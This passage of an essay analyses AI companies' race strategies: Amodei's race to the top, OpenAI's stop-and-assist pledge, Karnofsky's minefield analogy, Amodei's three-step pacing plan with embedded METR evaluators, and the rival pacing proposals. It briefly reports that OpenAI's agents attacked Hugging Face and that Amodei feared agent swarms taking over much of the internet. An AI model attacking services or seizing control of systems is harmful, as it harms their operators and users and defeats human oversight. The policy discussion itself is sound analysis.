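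Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The first calculation gives an idea of how much speeding up is too much. If Anthropic didn't exist and every developer's risk was 50%, the total risk would be 50%. Suppose Anthropic exists, has a risk of 10% and finishes first 10% of the time. Its presence then makes the world safer only if it raises the other developers' risk by less than about four points. If it finishes first 30% of the time, the limit is about 17 points.

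The strategy works only if rivals want the same staff and customers, and if those people care about safety. If a rival ignores the pressure, Anthropic is left with the burden of its precautions and will still have sped up the field. Zvi objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even Anthropic's own practices are badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can run a race to the top from second place. This is a good argument against using the strategy to justify being in front. But Amodei also says authoritarian states must not build AI first, which gives him a separate reason to want some companies in front. He therefore still supports something like the one-team strategy for countries, although he rejects it for companies.

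### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to building AGI and to start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

Both halves of the promise, stopping and assisting, reduce the risk. With five equally strong developers, one of which is careful, and the same risks as before, the total risk is 42%. If one of the other four stops while the remaining three, which have promised nothing, carry on, the careful project's chance of finishing first rises from 20% to 25% and the total risk falls to 40%. If the developer that stops also hands over its staff and computers, and this doubles the careful project's strength, the total falls to 34%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the assistance,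 which the careful project has to be willing to accept.

OpenAI would have to decide that the trigger had been met, and it has strong commercial reasons to decide that it hadn't. It could say that Anthropic isn't careful enough or has only a 45% chance of success, and outsiders couldn't easily prove it wrong.

It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιεύει νέο πλαίσιο αρχών για την AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says no laboratory can secure a good outcome alone, and that it may sometimes need to work with governments, international bodies and other AGI projects. This is much vaguer than a promise to stop competing. In its public policy agenda in June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide how it builds AI. In November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised commercial competition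 because it "helps prevent a concentration of power". A company that believes this has both a principled and a commercial reason not to help the leader.

### A minefield with several careful runners

Karnofsky's essay *Racing through a minefield* (2022) combines the two strategies for a group of cautious developers. It compares AI development to a race across a minefield. Anyone who runs too fast may set off a mine that kills everybody, but if the cautious developers stand still, a reckless one may get across first or blow everyone up.

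He suggests that cautious developers look for safe ways to build AI, warn other developers about the dangers and try to agree on a slower pace. They should spread knowledge of the dangers and how to avoid them, but secure any knowledge that would help reckless developers go faster. They should also help watch for dangerous projects and use their own safe AI systems to defend against dangerous ones.

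The plan needs the cautious developers to trust one another, but it doesn't assume that the reckless ones will cooperate. If they refuse, the cautious group has to stay far enough ahead for its defences to work. The example with three later projects shows why it helps to combine defence and sharing. If the first safe AGI can halve the risk from each later project, the chance of survival rises from 11% to 38%. It rises to 46% if the later developers have also adopted safety theory that cuts each project's original risk to 40%.

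### Amodei's three steps

By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought that competing over safety was enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, though he didn't want to halt training.

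He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
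3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify what the other side is doing.

Anthropic can carry out the first step alone, and if its rivals refuse, it loses some secrecy and staff time. The second step fails if a leading company stays out, because the others would lose ground by keeping to the limits. The third needs China's cooperation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China in the meantime, so that it couldn't overtake during a slowdown. This may protect the lead that makes a slowdown feasible, but it makes China less likely to cooperate.

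Rivals responded quickly. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace AI development and said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

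Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also expressed support, but that the two governments that matter most did not. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut China out of governing the technology.

### What the companies have done since

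The first step has gone furthest. In October 2026 Anthropic gave company computers, office space and access to internal systems to six people from METR. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Less trusted evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, examines one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. In November OpenAI began its own trial with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

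METR now works inside both companies. If its agreements allow, it could tell each of them about a dangerous mistake without revealing which company made it. This would have been useful when both were running faulty security tests.

But the evaluators depend on the companies they examine. CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them and had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Zvi thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to hide. Still, the arrangement has produced information that competitors and legislators can use. METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

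Companies have not agreed on the second step. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had explained to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree on one. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published different plans within hours of each other.

OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better models have lower perplexity. Jakub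 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from training models to reason step by step. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. The plan also leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

Amodei now wants a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Courts would then handle a rival's refusal to comply, at least within the United States.

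In the meantime, Anthropic is waiting 14 days as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that AI will reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days each time would then add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because Anthropic can keep working with its older models while it waits. But 60 days is longer than a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index, so a company that adopted the longer wait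 alone could expect to lose the top spot.

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about what it has given up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait and Anthropic decides what qualifies. METR's staff may be able to check some of this from inside.

There has been little progress on the third step. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, a move Amodei welcomed, but neither government has agreed to slow down.
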